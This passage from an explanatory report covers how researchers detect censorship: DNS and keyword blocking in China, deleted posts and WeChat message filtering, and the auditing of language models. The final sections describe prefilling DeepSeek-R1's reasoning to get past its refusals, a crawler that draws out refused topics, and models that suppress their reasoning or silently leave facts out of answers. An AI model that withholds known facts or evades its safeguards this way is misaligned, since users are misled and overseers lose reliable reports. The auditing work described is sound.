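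OONI doesn't count either case as confirmed, because it uses that label only when a result matches a known fingerprint, such as the text of a block page or a false address it has linked to censorship. For example, a lookup of Instagram in Iran returned the address that hosts the country's block page. OONI calls other suspicious differences anomalies, and most real blocking falls into this group. The blocks that users are least likely to recognise therefore tend to get the weaker label. To strengthen the evidence, OONI recommends checking whether a site fails in the same way in every test on the same network.

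### False alarms

Many large sites keep copies on servers around the world, so a volunteer and the control may receive different addresses that are both correct. *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Sundara Raman, Virkud and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the dating site match.com, which redirects British visitors to a British version with a different address and different content. A simple comparison with the American version could flag this as censorship. But researchers can't ignore every difference that involves a well-known company's servers, because China's censors often return false addresses that belong to Facebook or Twitter.

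Sometimes the website itself turns visitors away. In April 2021, tests of 75 American government and military domains found the correct address 98.35% of the time from the United States but only 36.06% of the time from China. In another 19.06% of the Chinese tests, the lookup failed with an error that earlier research had traced to American servers rejecting Chinese requests. Sundara Raman and colleagues warn that several studies would have counted these failures as Chinese censorship.

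A volunteer's settings can also distort the results. OONI recorded a "confirmed" block of the BBC in Australia because the volunteer's device was using a Russian DNS server. In Myanmar, some volunteers used foreign DNS servers and so avoided the false addresses that local providers gave out. Researchers concluded that providers were using either DNS blocking or address blocking, when in fact they were using both.

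In a heavily censored country, most anomalies may still reflect real blocking. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) checked DNS anomalies from OONI tests against the Great Firewall, China's national censorship system. The firewall did block 429 of the 457 domains with anomalies in Beijing and 422 of the 461 in Shanghai. False alarms would probably make up a larger share in a country that blocks few sites.

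### Testing from a distance

OONI has data only where and when volunteers run its tests. When social networks became inaccessible in Sudan during unrest on 11 April 2019, its volunteers had tested Facebook on only one day, 8 April. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform that needs no volunteers. It sends requests to existing machines in each country, such as web servers and routers, and infers from their responses whether something interfered on the way. The researchers avoid home computers to reduce the risk to individuals.

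Censored Planet combines several techniques. One, Quack, uses echo servers, which return whatever they receive. Researchers send a message containing the name of a possibly banned site, with harmless messages before and after it as controls. If only the message with the name repeatedly fails to come back, something on the path probably reacted to the name. Hyperquack does the same with ordinary web servers. Researchers first request invented sites to learn a server's usual error page, then request a real site that the server doesn't host. A reset or a block page instead of that error page suggests censorship. A third technique, Satellite, asks DNS servers in many countries for a site's address and compares their answers with those of trusted servers.

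The most indirect technique, Augur, tests whether a website can reach a distant router when the researchers control neither. It relies on routers that number all the packets (small units of data) they send with a single counter. The researchers check a router's counter, then send the website a connection request that appears to come from the router. The website replies to the router, which never asked to connect and so sends back a rejection, raising its counter by one. If a censor blocks the website's reply, the router sends no rejection and the counter doesn't get this extra increase. Because routers send other packets too, the researchers repeat the test and analyse the results statistically.

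In its first 20 months, from August 2018, Censored Planet collected 21.8 billion results. It tested about 2,000 domains a week, using more than 95,000 machines in 221 countries and territories. About 1.5 billion results looked like blocking. The researchers compared the pages they received with known block pages and harmless errors, and discarded roughly a third of these results as false alarms.

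Using many machines matters because blocking can differ between networks in the same country. Sundara Raman and colleagues found large differences within Russia and Italy but much more consistent blocking in China and Iran. Tests from a single volunteer's machine in Moscow might therefore misrepresent censorship in Russia as a whole.

Censored Planet repeats its measurements every week, which gives each country a baseline and makes sudden changes visible. The researchers identified 15 notable events, ten of them previously unreported. After the bombings in Sri Lanka on 21 April 2019, the measured blocking of social networks rose from 0.1% to 2%. Censored Planet found 22 blocked sites, compared with the seven that other organisations had found. According to most reports, the ban had ended by 1 May, but blocking spiked again in the week of 12 May.

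The platform detected widespread DNS blocking in Norway from December 2019, including of match.com and Human Rights Watch, but this result is less certain. In 2023, Sundara Raman and colleagues wrote that the earlier analysis had overestimated censorship in some cases, and gave match.com as an example of a false alarm. They did not retract the Norwegian finding, and a site's redirects alone would not easily explain a sudden rise in detected blocking across many sites. Still, researchers would need to check each site before concluding that Norway had blocked it.

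### Finding the filter on the path

These comparisons can show that something interferes with a connection, but usually not where. *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn and colleagues, 2007) located some of the filters that the Great Firewall used to block banned words. When a filter detected such a word in a web request, it sent reset packets to both computers, and each closed the connection as if the other had asked it to.

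The researchers located the filters using the "time to live", a number in every packet that limits how far it can travel. Each router on the path lowers the number by one, and a router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. The researchers first opened a normal connection to a Chinese website. They then sent a request containing "FALUN", from the name of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, with a time to live too low to reach the site. They resent the request, raising the number by one each time, until a reset came back. If 11 produced no reset and 12 did, the filter was at the twelfth router. The website couldn't have sent the reset, because the request never reached it.

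The team tested 296 websites over two weeks and found 122 filtering routers along 389 paths. Only 29.6% of the filtering happened at the first router inside China, and in one case the filter was 13 routers into the country. The internet provider ChinaNET did 83.3% of the filtering. A 2011 study found keyword filters mostly at the edges of China's network, so the 2007 map may not have stayed accurate for long.

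The filtering was also inconsistent. The team received no resets on the paths to 84 of the 296 websites, or about 28%. In a separate test, they sent requests to Yahoo's Chinese site for 72 hours, alternating between "FALUN" and the harmless word "TEST". At some times of day, more than a quarter of the banned requests got through, possibly because the network was busy. The researchers needed the harmless word because the firewall blocked all communication between the two computers for 90 seconds after each reset, and they might otherwise have mistaken this block for a reaction to the next word they tested.

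Crandall and colleagues argue that a filter doesn't need to catch every banned word, because knowing it exists encourages people to censor themselves. Since a filter sometimes lets banned words through, one successful request doesn't prove that a word is allowed.

### Guessing new banned words from known ones

The researchers also wanted to find out which words China banned. Testing a whole dictionary would have been slow and put a heavy load on other people's servers, so they used latent semantic analysis, which finds related terms from the texts they appear in, to choose the most promising words to test.

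They started with the text of links in the Chinese Wikipedia, which gave them 942,033 terms in 94,863 articles. They put these into a table, X, with a row for each term and a column for each article. Each entry is

weight = (n / N) · log(D / d)

where n is the number of times the term appears in the article, N is the number of terms in the article, D is the number of articles and d is the number that contain the term. Suppose a term accounts for 2 of the 100 terms in an article. If it appears in only 95 articles, its weight is 0.02 × ln(94,863/95), or about 0.14. If it appears in half of all articles, its weight is about 0.014. Common terms therefore count for less.

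Next, they split the table into three parts:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

U relates the terms to underlying patterns, V relates the articles to the same patterns, and Σ gives the strength of each pattern. The researchers kept only the 600 strongest patterns, which removes much of the variation due to individual writers' choice of words. Each term then becomes a list of 600 numbers. Two terms whose lists have a high cosine similarity tend to concern related subjects, even if they never appear in the same article.

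The team chose 12 starting concepts, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Taiwan and Germany, and tested a list of the 2,500 terms closest to each. Each list took 3.5 hours on average. At that speed, testing every term, including those not on the lists, would have taken about eight weeks. After removing 56 false positives by hand, the team was left with 122 banned terms.

As a control, they tested 2,500 random terms and found four banned ones. The 500 terms closest to the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper associated with Falun Gong, included 16 banned terms. The method's success depended heavily on the starting concept. The list for Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, contained no banned terms, although an earlier version of the method had found several.

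Some banned terms, such as "conversion rate" and the name of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had no obvious political meaning. The state's Chinese name ends in two characters that stand for "falen". Crandall and colleagues found that these two characters alone triggered a reset, probably because people had used them as a disguised spelling of "Falun".

### Measuring China's DNS blocking

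*How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) studied DNS blocking on a much larger scale with a system called GFWatch. When someone looks up a banned site, the Great Firewall sends a forged answer that usually arrives before the real one. The forged addresses often belong to real companies, so they aren't obviously false.

GFWatch sends DNS queries from the United States to two computers in China that cannot answer them, so any answer must come from the firewall. It then repeats the test from inside China for every domain that triggered an answer. It tests each domain at least three times a day because packets can get lost and the firewall sometimes fails under heavy load.

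Between April and December 2020, GFWatch tested 534 million domains and found that the firewall censored about 311,000. After grouping related censored domains, Hoang and colleagues found that only 1.3% of the groups were among the 100,000 most popular sites, so a test limited to popular sites would have missed nearly all the censored groups.

The firewall seemed to have blocked about 41,000 of the domains by accident. The researchers added random characters before and after blocked names to see which part triggered the filter. For example, the firewall blocked mentorproject.org because the name contains torproject.org, the site of the anonymity network Tor. Filters for three short names, including 919.com, blocked about 15,000 unrelated domains that end in the same characters.

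The team found that forged answers also spread beyond China, leaving false records for 77,000 censored domains in public DNS services such as Google's and Cloudflare's. A control outside the country can therefore receive a forged answer too, which could make a blocked site look normal when researchers compare the two answers.

### A provincial firewall that remote tests missed

In August 2023, internet users in Henan, a province of China, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, rented a server there and discovered a separate provincial firewall. It sent connection resets containing 10 bytes of data, which the national firewall's resets lacked.

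To see whether other provinces had one, the researchers set up pairs of computers in seven Chinese cities and three locations abroad. The receiving computers accepted connections but never sent any data, and the researchers stopped both sides from sending resets. Any reset that arrived must have come from equipment in between. On 10 July 2024, they tested 10,000 popular domains three times, with these results:

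| Direction of the connection | Domains blocked |
|---|---|
| From other Chinese cities to abroad | About 479 |
| From Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, to abroad | 594 |
| From Zhengzhou to other Chinese cities | About 122 |
| Between other Chinese cities | 0 |
| From the United States to China | 411 (440 to Nanjing) |

Connections into Henan did not trigger the provincial firewall, so a remote test like Censored Planet's would have missed it. Remote tests would also have missed 68 domains, including google.com, that the national firewall blocked only for users inside China. A USENIX article by the team behind GFWeb, a successor to GFWatch, recommends testing from both sides of the firewall and with several protocols.

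Between late 2023 and March 2025, the Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million domains at some point, compared with 741,542 for the national firewall, according to Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall* (2025). Much of the difference came from crude rules, such as one that blocked every address ending in .com.au, which many Australian businesses use. Wu and colleagues found no provincial firewalls in the other six cities, but they used servers in commercial data centres and tested only the TLS stage, so they may have missed blocking that home users there face.

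### Proving that a block is deliberate

Researchers have made silent blocking provable by combining four steps, each of which helps rule out innocent explanations:

| Step | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Compare with a control | The site is down for everyone |
| Test from many vantage points | One user's device or network is at fault |
| Repeat the test | The fault is temporary |
| Locate the filter | The website itself is rejecting visitors |

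Repeated tests help rule out random faults. If a site fails 5% of the time by chance, five independent attempts in a row would all fail only about once in three million tries. But an American government site that rejects Chinese visitors would fail every time from every network in China and still work from the control, so it would pass the first three tests for censorship. Researchers can rule out this explanation by showing that the interference comes from between the user and the site, as Crandall and colleagues did with packets that could not reach their destination. These steps apply only partly to language models, and network tests can't detect a search engine that loads normally but leaves out results.

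## How researchers found deleted posts, keyword lists and missing search results

Much of China's censorship happens inside websites and apps that load normally. A social network deletes a post, a chat app fails to deliver a message, or a search engine leaves out some of its results. To detect this, researchers need to know what would have appeared without it. They have saved posts before censors could delete them, written their own, and sent messages between accounts they controlled.

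### Saving posts before censors read them

For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts used software to copy posts from 1,382 Chinese blogs, forums and similar sites before censors could delete them. During the first half of 2011, the software collected posts and repeatedly checked whether each one was still online. The researchers chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and gathered about 3.7 million posts. They analysed a random sample of 127,283.

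The method worked because censors read posts by hand, while the researchers' software copied them automatically. In the cases the team followed most closely, censors made the vast majority of deletions within 24 hours. The team could easily tell a deletion from a technical fault, because the sites left notices saying that a page had been deleted or was under investigation, sometimes with cartoon police officers. Readers would see such a notice only if they followed a link to the deleted post, so those who had never seen the link would not know that anything was missing.

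Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. The researchers had rated each topic's political sensitivity in advance, but the ratings only weakly predicted deletion. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics, 17% on moderately sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive, which included tennis and traffic in Beijing.

Events were a much better guide. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts and matched each to something in the news. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved protests or crowds offline, people who had organised them before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. They then used each topic as its own control:

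censorship magnitude = (% of posts deleted during the burst) − (% deleted at other times)

The average was 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

Whether a post criticised the government made little difference to whether censors deleted it. For three events with collective action potential, they deleted about 80% of posts, both critical and supportive. For three policy and news topics without it, they deleted about 10% of both kinds. They left up a post that called the one-child policy brutal, but deleted one that praised the government's work on housing demolition, because it discussed a bombing by a man whose home had been demolished. They also deleted many posts spreading a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the government, but it had sent crowds rushing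 to buy salt.

Pornography and criticism of the censors were exceptions. Censors deleted a large share of these posts whether or not there was a burst.

### Writing posts to test the censors

The 2013 study could only follow posts that had appeared online, so it missed any that a site stopped before publication. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts included these by submitting 1,200 posts of their own to 100 Chinese social media sites between April and July 2013.

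Some posts supported the government and others criticised it. Some were about events with collective action potential, such as villagers protesting over land taken for a golf course, and others were about events without it, such as a new policy on fines for drivers. The researchers randomly chose which posts each account would submit. They used the same keywords in both groups, had the same people write for both, and kept every post between 100 and 200 characters, so differences in vocabulary, style or length were unlikely to explain the results.

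Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or criticised the government made no clear difference. Writing about protests in Hong Kong or a protest that spread only online had no clear effect, which suggests that the censors cared mainly about crowds on the streets of mainland China.

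The experiment also showed that the earlier method, which could only save published posts, would have missed about a quarter of the posts. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. It held 40% of all the posts, and 63% of those never appeared.

This automated review explained almost none of the difference between the two kinds of event, because it relied on crude keyword matching. For example, it held more posts in favour of an anti-corruption policy than against it, apparently because those posts used the word "corruption" more often. Human censors later corrected many of its mistakes.

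King and colleagues also set up their own social media site in China, which they kept closed to the public. They bought standard forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the government. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers had also inferred a set of likely keywords by seeing which of their posts other sites held back. They were then able to compare these with a keyword list that a software supplier offered its clients, a check that outside testers can rarely make. The list was dated April 2013 and contained every inferred keyword related to an earlier event.

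### Disputes over what the deletions mean

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, object that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns asking the public to comment on policy proposals. Censors may have left up criticism that the government had invited while deleting uninvited criticism. They conclude that the evidence supports only a more cautious version of the theory.

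The earlier 2014 experiment provides some evidence on this. It included critical posts about subjects other than policy proposals, such as the investigation of a provincial vice-governor for misconduct. King and colleagues also followed 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a steamed-bun shop in December 2013, which nobody had been asked to comment on. Censors deleted 18% of the critical posts and 14% of the supportive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But these few cases from one year don't show how censors treated uninvited criticism in general.

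Other researchers question the claim about protests. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts published between 2009 and 2013 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found millions that discussed protests. Censors may have deleted some of them after only a few hours, and the 2013 study did not cover short posts like those on Weibo. Still, the number is hard to reconcile with a policy of deleting everything about collective action.

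Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, contrasts the position of King and colleagues with the view that censors mainly target news that threatens the regime's legitimacy. Tai and Fu (2020), in *Specificity, Conflict, and Focal Point*, compared 2,280 censored articles on the Chinese app WeChat with matched articles that stayed up. They argue that existing theories do not yet fully explain what Chinese censors remove.

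Good evidence shows that censors reacted strongly to collective action in 2011 and 2013. It is less clear that they tolerated criticism itself, since a post may have survived because the censors permitted it, the government had asked for it or nobody had noticed it.

### Checking whether a message arrives

WeChat used to warn users when it blocked a message. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, found that it had stopped by June 2016. The recipient still didn't receive the blocked message, but now neither person could tell that WeChat had blocked it unless they compared chat histories.

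For Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), researchers controlled both ends of the conversation. They registered four accounts, two with Chinese phone numbers, one with a Canadian number and one with an American number. They then sent messages from a Chinese account and checked whether the other accounts received them.

Researchers also had to decide which words to test. Some apps store their list of banned words on the user's device, where researchers can extract the whole list. WeChat's filter runs on the servers of its owner, Tencent, so outsiders can only guess words and test them. Citizen Lab tested 26,821 keywords that it had extracted from other Chinese apps. In group chats, 174 of them triggered a block, and more than half of these concerned the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. In one-to-one chats, only "Falun Gong" was blocked, in both simplified and traditional characters, and two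 months later it was no longer blocked. The true number of banned words was probably higher, since the test could find only words already on the researchers' list.

The foreign accounts also served as controls. WeChat filtered messages only for accounts registered with a Chinese phone number, and kept filtering them even if the user moved abroad or switched to a foreign number. A researcher who tested only with a Canadian account could have concluded that there was no filter.

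Citizen Lab used the same comparison to find websites blocked in WeChat's built-in browser. The researchers tested a million popular sites with a Chinese and a Canadian account, and repeated the test whenever the results differed because some blocks came and went. WeChat blocked 41 sites only for Chinese accounts. Most were gambling sites, but one belonged to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which had reported on the Panama Papers. The web version of WeChat showed the same warning for every blocked site, that it might contain "malicious fraud content". Users could therefore see that WeChat had blocked the journalists' site, but might have mistaken political censorship for protection against fraud.

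WeChat changed its blocked words as the news changed. In August 2016 it blocked a combination of words about a general strike in the city of Lianyungang, but it had stopped by November. In early 2020, according to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020), it blocked neutral information about the coronavirus as well as criticism of the government. Fifty-one of the blocked combinations referred to official policies that news media in China had already reported (South China Morning Post, *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China*).

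A screenshot published by the Committee to Protect Journalists, CPJ (2020), shows an American WeChat account sending a Chinese account the words for "U.S. Centers for Disease Control" and "coronavirus". The message never arrived. Some blocks lasted only days, and WeChat later lifted this one, so anyone who ran the test afterwards would have missed it.

### Finding the words that trigger a block

When a long message disappears, the researcher has to find out which words caused it. If a single word is responsible, the researcher can find it by sending each half of the message separately, then splitting the half that fails to arrive and repeating the process until one word is left. This takes about seven rounds for 100 words.

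Halving often fails on WeChat because many of its rules block a message only when it contains several terms together. In 2016 WeChat blocked any group message from a Chinese account that contained "June 4", "student" and "democracy movement", even if the sender was a student born on 4 June who was reading a book about democracy movements. Each term got through when sent alone. If halving puts "June 4" in one half and "student" in the other, both halves get through and the search ends without finding the blocked combination.

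A researcher can avoid this by finding the shortest opening part of the message that WeChat still blocks. The last term in that part must belong to the combination. The researcher keeps that term and searches the text before it the same way. Suppose a blocked message contains eight terms in this order: rain, June 4, bus, student, tea, democracy movement, lamp, cat.

| Terms sent | Does the message arrive? | Conclusion |
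|---|---|---|
| The first five | Yes | |
| The first six | No | "Democracy movement" is needed |
| The first three + democracy movement | Yes | |
| The first four + democracy movement | No | "Student" is needed |
| Rain + student + democracy movement | Yes | |
| Rain + June 4 + student + democracy movement | No | "June 4" is needed |
| June 4 + student + democracy movement | No | These three are enough |

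In a long text, the researcher can find each cut-off point by halving the range of possible positions. For an article of 1,000 words, that takes about 10 messages per term, or just over 30 for a combination of three. Removing one word at a time could take 1,000 messages.

Researchers had been using a procedure to find which keyword combinations caused news articles to be blocked. In *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, Xiong and Knockel (2019) corrected some subtle flaws in this procedure and produced a version that needs only 10.3% as many messages on average. Sending fewer messages matters because Chinese platforms have made it harder to register accounts for testing.

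Whether a message is blocked can also depend on the order and spacing of its words. WeChat blocked the phrase "June 4 Memorial" but delivered a sentence that contained "June fourth" and "memorial" separately. Researchers therefore have to test whether a rule applies to an exact phrase or to words anywhere in the message.

### Search results that look complete

An empty page of search results is harder to interpret than a missing message, because there may be no matching pages. A tester can check by adding the suspect words to a search that should have results. On a search engine that lets users join terms with "or", a search for "weather or Port Ansel strike" should find at least as many pages as a search for "weather" alone. If it finds none, a rule probably blocks the added words.

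Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), by Jeffrey Knockel, Ken Kato and Emile Dirks, compared eight search services available in China. They included the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft's Bing, as well as the search functions of Weibo, the video platforms Bilibili and Douyin, and the shopping site Jingdong. The researchers found more than 60,000 different rules that removed some or all of the search results.

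*Chinese censorship following the death of Li Keqiang* (Knockel and Dirks, 2023) examines searches after the death of China's former premier and describes "hard" and "soft" censorship rules. Under hard censorship, the service removes every result, while under soft censorship it shows results only from approved sources.

With soft censorship, the user sees what looks like an ordinary page of results. Suppose a search for Port Ansel returns ten articles, all from government websites and state newspapers. Each article is real, and nothing on the page shows that the service has left out a survivor's memoir or a historian's blog. A tester could search for a similar strike elsewhere and compare the sources. If that search also returns blogs, forums and foreign newspapers, while the Port Ansel search only ever returns the same few official sites, the service is probably using a list of approved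 sites. The tester could then search for the memoir's exact title to see whether the service still leaves it out.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a service censors. Knockel and colleagues found that Baidu had more rules than Bing, but that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results. One rule against "June 4", for example, would replace more than a thousand rules against longer phrases that contain it. On average, Bing also restricted results from more websites. The researchers therefore doubt that foreign companies resist Chinese censorship demands better than domestic ones. Microsoft told Fox News that it was looking into the findings but had not yet fully analysed them.

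Rules can also affect people they were not meant for. Citizen Lab had earlier found that Bing failed to suggest some politically sensitive Chinese names to users in the United States as they typed. Microsoft found and fixed a misconfiguration that was blocking valid suggestions. But Knockel told Vice that he knew of no change in Bing's overall tendency to censor such suggestions outside China. Although some names had reappeared, the suggestions had always fluctuated, so this did not prove that the problem was solved.

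### What carries over to language models

The most useful technique for testing models is the minimal pair, two requests that differ in only one way. King and colleagues came close to this in 2014 by using the same keywords in posts about different events. Liu and colleagues came closer when they tested the collective action theory on chatbots. Social media researchers had to avoid posting near-identical texts, which might attract attention, but an auditor can ask a chatbot hundreds of near-identical questions in separate conversations.

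WeChat filters Chinese and foreign accounts differently. A chatbot provider can also vary its filters by user, which suggests that auditors should test with accounts from several countries. Some blocks on WeChat were short-lived, which is a reason to repeat the tests over months, especially after major news events. King and colleagues predicted poorly which topics censors would delete, suggesting that auditors should also test topics that don't seem sensitive.

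The procedure for cutting down a message depends on the filter responding the same way each time, and a language model often doesn't. If a model refuses 80% of the time when the triggering words are present, and a search has ten steps at which it should refuse, the chance that it refuses at all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A single answer instead of a refusal could send the search in the wrong direction. Sending each request 11 times and following the majority result raises the chance of success to about 89%, but takes 110 requests instead of 10.

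Even then, there may be no exact combination of words that triggers a refusal. Taking out one word might lower the refusal rate from 80% to 60%, and taking out another might lower it to 35%. The auditor can measure how much each word contributes, but any line between a blocked request and a permitted one would be arbitrary.

A model also responds to what a request means. It would probably understand that the student with a June birthday was not discussing Tiananmen, and it might refuse a question about the massacre that contained none of WeChat's banned words. Deleting words can change the question. If an auditor removes "Port Ansel" from "Who ordered the shooting at Port Ansel?", the model may ask which shooting the user means, and the auditor can't tell from that reply whether the topic is restricted. Substituting another town's name keeps the question complete.

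Keyword tests are still useful for filters outside the model, which may well use lists of banned words. When DeepSeek's service returned an error for questions about a liquor company's annual report, an auditor could have removed parts of the report to find the passage that triggered it. But this would only show what the filter blocks, and the model itself might still avoid the subject with that passage removed.

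The hardest problem is that a chatbot's answer has no uncensored original to compare it with. King and colleagues had copies of the deleted posts, and Citizen Lab knew what it had sent. If a model leaves out who ordered the shooting, there was never a fuller answer for the auditor to recover. DeepSeek's written reasoning is the closest substitute because it sometimes contains material that the final answer omits, but fine-tuning can shape the reasoning too.

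The test for approved sources doesn't carry over well to models either. Each search result names its website, so a researcher can see that independent sites are missing. A model's answer usually blends what it learned from many texts without naming them, so an account based entirely on state newspapers can read like one based on all the coverage of the strike. An auditor has to check the answer's facts one by one against other accounts, then find out whether the model had learned the facts it left out.

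## Finding the topics a model refuses and the facts it withholds

An auditor can compare a suspect topic with a matched control only after thinking of the topic. Pan and Xu, for instance, found higher refusal rates in Chinese models by asking a prepared set of questions, but those questions could not reveal restrictions on other subjects. When a model gives a false answer, the auditor also has to show that the model had learned the truth. Researchers have worked on these problems separately, using a program that searches for refused topics for the first and a set of questions whose answers they can check fact by fact for the second.

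### Making a model list its own forbidden topics

In January 2025, many users noticed that DeepSeek claimed ignorance when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, cited this as a reason to audit a model's internal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers wrote the first few words of that reasoning in a tone of agreement, the model continued it and described the protests in detail.

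Researchers call this technique prefilling. It works because a model generates each token based on the text so far, and a refusal is unlikely to follow the start of a helpful answer.

The discovery raised the question of what else the model knew but refused to discuss. To find out, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built the Iterated Prefill Crawler. It resembles the crawlers that search engines use, which follow the links on each page to find more pages. ConceptDoppler had also used known banned words to find new ones, but it took related terms from Wikipedia, while this crawler gets them from the model it is testing. It repeats four steps:

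1. **Draw out terms.** The software asks the model about a seed term, which at first is just "a sensitive topic". It prefills the reply with the start of a list of subjects to avoid, and the model continues the list. The software keeps only the first ten terms, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
2. **Remove duplicates.** The software translates Chinese terms into English and turns each term into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It drops terms that are too similar to earlier ones.
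3. **Test for refusal.** The model writes six requests for help with the term, then receives them as a user would send them, with no prefilled text. If it refuses to write or answer at least three of the six, the term counts as refused.
4. **Continue from there.** The software picks a refused term at random as the next seed.

The third step matters because a model might add almost anything to a list that someone else has started, so the crawler treats the items on the list only as guesses.

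Six requests are only a rough test. If a model refuses half of all requests on a topic, it has about a 66% chance of refusing at least three out of six, so the crawler would miss about one such topic in three. It would also include about one in ten of the topics that the model refuses only 20% of the time.

The wording of the requests also affects which refusals are found. At first, Rager and colleagues put each term into a fixed question such as "What do you think of [topic]?" This revealed refusals on subjects like fraud, but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a question about the model's personal preferences. Having the model write its own requests solved much of this problem.

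### A test with a known answer

To measure how much the crawler misses, the researchers needed a model whose restrictions they already knew. They chose Tulu-3-8B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. As a baseline, they asked the model in many different ways what it refuses to discuss.

With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 83% of the known topics, compared with 77% for simply asking. The paper's abstract gives the crawler's total as 31 of the 36 topics, but the results table adds up to 30. The table is probably right, since 30 out of 36 is 83% and the text lists six topics that neither method found.

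The crawler therefore found only two more topics than simply asking, which needed fewer prompts. Both methods found every topic involving harmful content. Four of the six topics they missed were requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to describe a dream. A developer might train a model to decline these requests without the model associating them with words like "forbidden" or "sensitive".

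### What the crawler found in DeepSeek and Perplexity's model

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned to reason in the style of its larger R1 model. The crawl found refusals in 12 categories of topic sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and censorship. Simply asking the model did not reveal this pattern, and the original Llama did not show it. The models differed much less on illegal activities, which they all tended to refuse.

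An auditor might not have thought of some of the terms, such as the 2022 Russian invasion of Ukraine and COVID-19 vaccination. Others were useless, including "any possible problems" and an apology that the software had mistaken for a topic, so someone still has to read through the results. The crawler's recall of 0.83 was measured on Tulu. We don't know what share of the DeepSeek model's restrictions it found, because nobody outside DeepSeek has a full list of them.

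The researchers also tested R1-1776, which the AI search company Perplexity had fine-tuned from DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship. Perplexity had checked the model with a fixed set of questions and found no censorship. The 70-billion-weight version refused none of the Chinese political categories at full precision, but an 8-bit copy, with its weights rounded to save memory, refused ten. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision version described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit copy refused with an apology.

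A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public API had been serving users the compressed version, and Perplexity fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The cause seems to have been an accident, though an attacker can deliberately plant refusals that appear only after compression. One possible explanation is that removing the censorship took only small changes to the weights, and rounding undid some of them.

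Where the researchers placed the prefilled text also affected which topics they found. In R1-1776, prefilling the start of the reasoning revealed 16 of 17 groups of sensitive topics, more than prefilling any other position. It missed Chinese historical events, which some of the other positions revealed, so a thorough search would need to prefill several positions.

### When a model skips its reasoning

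DeepSeek-R1-70B often refused without reasoning first. It wrote the marker that opens its reasoning, immediately followed by the marker that closes it, and then an apology. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression. The term refers only to the missing text and does not imply that the model had thoughts it held back.

When thought suppression was used to predict refusals in a balanced set of 300 responses, it occurred in 96% of the refusals (its recall), but only 60% of the responses that showed it were refusals (its precision). If the set contained 150 refusals and 150 other answers, about 144 of the refusals and 96 of the other answers had no reasoning.

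*Steering the CensorShip* reports a similar pattern in three smaller models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5. The researchers gave them 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably find objectionable. The last two columns here follow from the published rates:

| Model size (weights) | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Share of refusals that skipped reasoning | Share of responses without reasoning that were refusals |
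|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25.0% | 59.8% | 99% | 41% |
| 7 billion | 32.4% | 75.3% | 97% | 42% |
| 32 billion | 43.6% | 74.8% | 95% | 56% |

The same models skipped their reasoning on at most 3.0% of harmless prompts and 5.1% of harmful ones. Missing reasoning is therefore a much better sign of a politically sensitive topic than of a refusal.

Missing reasoning is more useful to an auditor than its 0.60 precision in predicting refusals suggests. When Rager and colleagues read the responses that had no reasoning but weren't refusals, some were brief, harmless answers. Others were longer and followed the Communist Party's official position. *Steering the CensorShip* describes the same tendency, especially on questions about China's sovereignty. Some of these false alarms may therefore be soft suppression, which a count of refusals would miss. An auditor could use missing reasoning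 to decide which answers to check first.

Rager and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised these responses and so produces them without reasoning. But skipping the reasoning does not seem to cause many refusals by itself. When they forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three. They also compared how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" over "Okay" as its next word, with and without reasoning. They interpret the resulting ratio of 3.43 as evidence that skipping the reasoning makes refusals more likely, but a ratio above one supports this only if the model favoured "Sorry" in the first place.

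Some suppression shows the opposite pattern, with material appearing in the reasoning but not in the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* compares DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics it censored most often. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords from the prompt than the answer did, which suggests that the model considered sensitive material and then left it out. This measure is rough, since reasoning often repeats the question and may be longer than the answer. An auditor who looked only for missing reasoning would overlook these cases, and so would the crawler, because the model had not refused.

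### Questions with checkable facts

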